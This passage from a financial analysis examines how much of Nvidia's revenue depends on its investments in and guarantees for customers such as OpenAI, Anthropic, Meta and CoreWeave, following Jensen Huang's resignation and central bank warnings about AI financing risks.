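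These figures exclude Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds, which Kress put at $32 billion in October, apparently down from the $36 billion of rental commitments Nvidia had disclosed in July. In the earlier example, a $2 billion promise led a lender to release the money for a $10 billion data center. If every commitment had the same effect in proportion to its size, $32 billion would support $160 billion of data centers containing about $107 billion of equipment. That is 23% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest pace, though neoclouds would buy the equipment over several years and could have financed some of it without the commitments.

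### The four cases side by side

These customers can be compared by how much of their money Nvidia supplies, whether they could have raised it elsewhere, and who bears the losses if they fail.

Based on Nvidia's new sales figures, its $3 billion stake equals an estimated 7% of what Meta spends on Nvidia's products in a year. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers are running at about $240 billion a year, or 30% of the $800 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh reports as the projected 2026 capital expenditure of five large technology companies. If Meta also spends 30% of its capital expenditure with Nvidia, it buys $42 billion of Nvidia's products a year. The true share could be somewhat higher than 7%, because Nvidia's latest quarter was its largest and Meta also buys from AMD.

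| Customer | Funding share | Would it have bought the chips without Nvidia's support? | Who loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 7%, within a range of 5% to 21% | Almost certainly | Nvidia, up to $3 billion on its shares |
| Anthropic | 13% to 37%, depending on the method | Very probably in 2026; less certain later | Nvidia, up to $10 billion on its shares; cloud companies with unpaid contracts |
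| OpenAI | 28% or more in every case tested | Uncertain in 2026; doubtful for the Ohio campus | Nvidia, on its shares and up to $105 billion of rent and power; cloud companies |
| CoreWeave | 9% to 10% | Probably, where it has a strong tenant | Mostly lenders; Nvidia, on its $2 billion of shares and up to $6.3 billion of unused capacity |
| Neoclouds without strong tenants | Unknown | Often not | Mostly lenders |

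The share of a customer's funding that comes from Nvidia is a poor measure of how much that customer needs Nvidia. Anthropic's share is higher than CoreWeave's, but Anthropic needs Nvidia less because it still has most of the money it has ever raised. CoreWeave has to borrow again every time it grows, and whether lenders agree can depend on Nvidia buying a few billion dollars of its shares or promising to rent its spare capacity. For OpenAI, both Nvidia's cash and Nvidia's credit appear to matter.

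Roughly $14 billion a quarter, or 12% of Nvidia's revenue, might depend on its support for customers. This estimate assumes that OpenAI accounts for a tenth of Nvidia's revenue and neoclouds for half of the sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. It also assumes that half of OpenAI's purchases and a third of the neoclouds' depend on that support. These assumptions are guesses, and the total includes a few sales twice because some of OpenAI's chips belong to neoclouds. The total also includes sales to customers who could not have paid without Nvidia's support, even though other buyers would probably have taken the chips during the shortage.

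### Huang's resignation and Kress's plans

On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. It gave no reason. Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief, and the board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

Five days later, board chair Harvey Jones told investors that Huang had left after revelations about private conduct that did not meet Nvidia's standards, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reported that Huang had an affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China, and that the board had been preparing to remove him. President Trump said the FBI was investigating romantic and business ties between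 the two. The woman had become managing director of Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company, in 2023, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*.

Jones attributed Huang's departure to his conduct and did not connect it with Nvidia's financing of customers. Jones declined to answer questions about the board's investigation, which was still under way. Huang said he was willing to return, but Jones ruled that out.

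Kress told analysts that Nvidia's "commitment to customers, partners, and shareholders will not change". She said Nvidia would still help finance data centers for selected customers, but that choosing them took a lot of work. She called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority". Osmonbekov reported that James Kisner of Water Tower Research, an equity research firm, expects her to continue Huang's strategy with "a little more conservatism".

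Nvidia's buybacks and dividends will limit what it can spend on other companies. Kress said Nvidia intended to use the remaining $227.3 billion of its buyback authorization by the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. That is about $45 billion a quarter, and dividends cost another $6 billion. At the latest quarter's profit of $65.3 billion, Nvidia would have about $14 billion a quarter left, slightly less than the $15.7 billion it had just spent on other companies' shares. If profits grow as Nvidia expects, it can afford to keep investing at that rate while carrying out the buybacks. Guarantees need no cash upfront, so if money is tighter, Nvidia might offer more of them and buy fewer shares in other companies.

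A permanent chief executive could change Nvidia's policy of financing its customers. Kerravala concluded that Nvidia had shown it could operate without Huang but had not shown who would decide its direction.

### Would demand fall without the financing?

In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that Nvidia has paid for so many of its customers' purchases that demand for its chips is likely to "fall off sharply" under a chief executive less willing to fund those purchases.

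If "sharply" means by 25%, Nvidia would lose $29 billion of revenue per quarter, about twice the $14 billion of doubtful sales in the rough estimate above. Hyperscalers pay for most of their chips with their own earnings and borrowing. If the whole loss came from the other data center customers, their purchases would have to fall by 61%, with no other buyer taking the unsold chips.

Baker's prediction will therefore come true only if the next chief executive cuts the financing deeply, customers find no other backers, and the chip shortage ends. Kress has announced no such cut, and Nvidia expects the shortage to last until at least January 2028. The prediction is more plausible after that, when OpenAI's Ohio campus is due to open and more of Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds take effect.

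Baker's point about indirect support is stronger. He argues that Amazon and Alphabet gave other investors a reason to trust Anthropic by investing in it. Nvidia's backing could do the same for a young neocloud, and the funding share would not capture this effect. The effect should weaken once a company has paying customers and investors can examine the numbers themselves.

His article describes a second way circular investments can mislead investors. The rise in the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares made up about half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026. Gains on Anthropic and SpaceX added $77 billion to Alphabet's earnings over the past year, roughly a third of the total. Baker calculates that without such gains, Amazon's share price would be close to 40 times its annual earnings instead of 21. For Alphabet, he gets 20 times instead of 15, though removing a full third of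 its earnings would give more than 22.

Nvidia's profits depend much less than Amazon's on gains from shares in other companies. Nvidia's holdings gained a net $1.8 billion in the latest quarter, about 3% of its net income. That total includes a $1 billion loss on private companies, so its listed shares must have gained about $2.8 billion. An investor worried about circular deals would look for their effects in Nvidia's revenue and Amazon's profit.

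David John Urban, a reader who replied to Baker's article, raised a different problem, which is that a company has to choose Nvidia if Nvidia provides the money. The company ought to compare the returns from spending $50 billion on a data center with Nvidia's chips and from spending perhaps half as much on one with another supplier's. Urban's claim is a fair description of the Ohio campus, where Nvidia's guarantee came with near-exclusive use of its systems, but it is too strong for a customer like Anthropic, which took Nvidia's investment and still runs much of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips.

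### Round trips, profits and paid use

In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith separates two fears that critics often combine. The first is that circular deals inflate revenue and lead investors to overvalue companies. The second is that the deals make the companies depend on one another, so that trouble at one spreads to the rest.

On the first fear, Smith asks whether the deals are vendor financing or "round-tripping". To illustrate round-tripping, he imagines two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising space on each other's websites. Both report higher revenue, but neither makes a profit or gains any cash, because the same money goes back and forth. Investors who look only at revenue might give both companies money they have not earned. Some companies did this during the dot-com boom, and such secret collusion is illegal.

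Nvidia's deals differ in several ways from two startups trading advertisements. Nvidia announced its largest investments publicly, though it kept some terms private, and its customers receive chips that they use or rent out. Nvidia also has plenty of cash left over, whereas the startups would have none. Profit alone would prove little, because a supplier with a high margin reports a profit even on sales it has funded itself. But if Nvidia had subtracted all $15.7 billion of its share purchases from its latest quarterly profit, almost $50 billion would have remained.

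Nvidia's revenue would be inflated in Smith's first sense only if much of its $115.8 billion were money it had recently paid out. Its share purchases that quarter could account for at most 14% of that revenue. But vendor financing can also produce sales that later disappear, as Lucent's did, so ruling out a round trip does not show that the demand will last.

Nvidia's forecasts suggest no early drop in demand. It expects revenue to rise 12% to about $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027, but that quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would grow only about 4%. It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75% after Huang resigned. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers put Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time their predecessors took.

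These forecasts come from Nvidia, whose financing helps some customers place the orders. If the 75% refers to total revenue, Nvidia would sell about $740 billion of products in fiscal 2028. *The Financial Structure of the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (Passmore, 2026) reports that the four largest hyperscalers were on course for more than $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, including land and buildings. Nvidia's customers would have to spend far more than they do today, and some would probably ask Nvidia for financing.

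Revenue from people who use AI is better evidence of lasting demand. In Nvidia's August results, Huang called the output of AI models "productive and profitable", but he had an interest in saying so. Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence because most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage and could stop at any time.

Revenue from paid AI use is still small compared with chip sales. At their pace in early 2026, Anthropic would take in about $33 billion a year and OpenAI about $23 billion, which together equal 12% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest pace. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because both laboratories have probably grown since, chips last for several years, and hyperscalers also use them for advertising and for other cloud customers. But it still supports Paulo Carvão's statement, in a 2025 Bloomberg article that Smith quotes, that AI companies have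 real products and customers, "but their spending is still outpacing monetization".

Nvidia covers only a small part of that gap. Its $58.1 billion is about 8% of the four hyperscalers' projected capital expenditure for 2026 and less than a tenth of the $680 billion of debt that companies had issued for advanced computing by October. If investors are paying for more AI capacity than users will ever want, most of the money comes from lenders and hyperscalers' shareholders, who would keep supplying it for a while even if Nvidia stopped investing.

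### What Nvidia would lose in a slump

Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed". If AI spending falters, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its shares in AI companies will lose value. This only requires chip orders and those companies' share prices to fall together, which they almost certainly would.

Nvidia is much more exposed to a fall in sales than to a fall in the value of the shares it bought. If its annual revenue fell by 25%, it would lose about $116 billion of sales and, at a 75% margin, $87 billion of gross profit. If the shares it bought over the nine months lost half their value, it would take a one-time loss of another $29 billion, about a third as much as the lost gross profit. Even if those shares became worthless, the $58.1 billion loss would be less than one quarter's profit and less than 2% of Nvidia's market value, which was $3.7 trillion on November 18.

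Kisner also said that a "really cynical" observer could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand. He didn't quite make the accusation himself, and said Nvidia's free cash flow was large enough to pay for the investments. He explained that Nvidia has good reason to keep investing because it has the cash and the stock market has rewarded it for spending the money this way. The same incentive would make it hard for Nvidia to stop before the market turned.

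The summary of *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, a 2026 commentary by Rana Foroohar of the Financial Times, compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower and asks what would happen if it collapsed.

A collapse would happen only if one customer's failure brought down others before new tenants or lenders could replace it. OpenAI is the most likely customer to cause this. The Bloomberg article that Smith quotes describes a $300 billion contract between OpenAI and Oracle, and agreements worth up to $22.4 billion between OpenAI and CoreWeave. Oracle and CoreWeave both buy Nvidia's chips and have large debts. If OpenAI could not pay, they would lose income that their lenders are counting on, and would probably order fewer chips.

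Nvidia could survive this, because its guarantees expose it to at most $118 billion, which is less than two quarters' profit and mostly spread over 20 years. The neoclouds and their lenders are in a much weaker position, so Foroohar's image fits the companies that depend on Nvidia better than Nvidia itself.

### How losses could spread

Central banks began discussing Smith's second fear in November 2026. Roach (2026) noted in *Meet Your Overlords* that three major ones had discussed AI financing within weeks of each other. They were more concerned about who would bear the losses if AI earned too little than about whether Nvidia's sales were genuine.

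The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven companies, including Nvidia and Meta, do not record as debt. According to Lichtenberg, more than $1 trillion is for leases that have not started. The rest is residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay even for what it doesn't use. These are maximum amounts, and the Fed warned that they are not directly comparable with debt. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees would equal about 4% of a total that size.

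Losses on these commitments could spread through the companies that lend against them. If a tenant fails, the developer that borrowed against its rent may be unable to repay its lenders, such as life insurers and business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller businesses. A fund with losses may have to sell other assets to pay investors who want their money back. Those sales would lower prices and raise borrowing costs for companies unrelated to AI.

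Some of these lenders were already under pressure. According to 樊, the Fed reported that the prices of business development companies had fallen, that funds were still restricting withdrawals, and that leverage at life insurers was high by historical standards. The Fed judged the banking system to be sound, although the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities. Many of those borrowers, such as the large technology companies, would survive a slump.

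Losses could spread further if nobody knows who has them. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said the lack of transparency "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". Investors who can't tell which companies are in danger may sell all of them, much as they did in October, when alarm over CoreWeave's debts led them to sell Oracle and other neoclouds too. Barr also said the companies' outside commitments had grown faster than their recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

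Chip orders also now depend directly on share prices, because some of the largest buyers are selling shares to pay for data centers. Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion of Class C stock at market prices. If its share price halved, it would have to issue twice as many shares to raise the same amount, or build less. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on November 10 that disappointing returns from AI could cause a large fall in the stock market (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction*, 2026).

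The ECB warned in its November review that current valuations depended on very ambitious earnings forecasts for AI companies, and that these companies were still adding debt. More debt makes a company less able to absorb disappointing earnings, which could then lower share prices and hurt lenders at the same time.

The Fed also surveyed 23 financial professionals in September and October, and 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Their concerns included cyberattacks and high share prices as well as complicated financing, so the survey doesn't show how many were worried about supplier deals in particular.

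In a slump, Nvidia's support could either reduce or increase lenders' losses. If OpenAI stopped paying rent in Ohio, Nvidia would cover the payments up to its limit, and the landlord's lenders might lose little or nothing. Lenders that relied on Nvidia's promise to rent some of a neocloud's capacity when they financed its chips would have much less protection, because Nvidia would owe them nothing directly.
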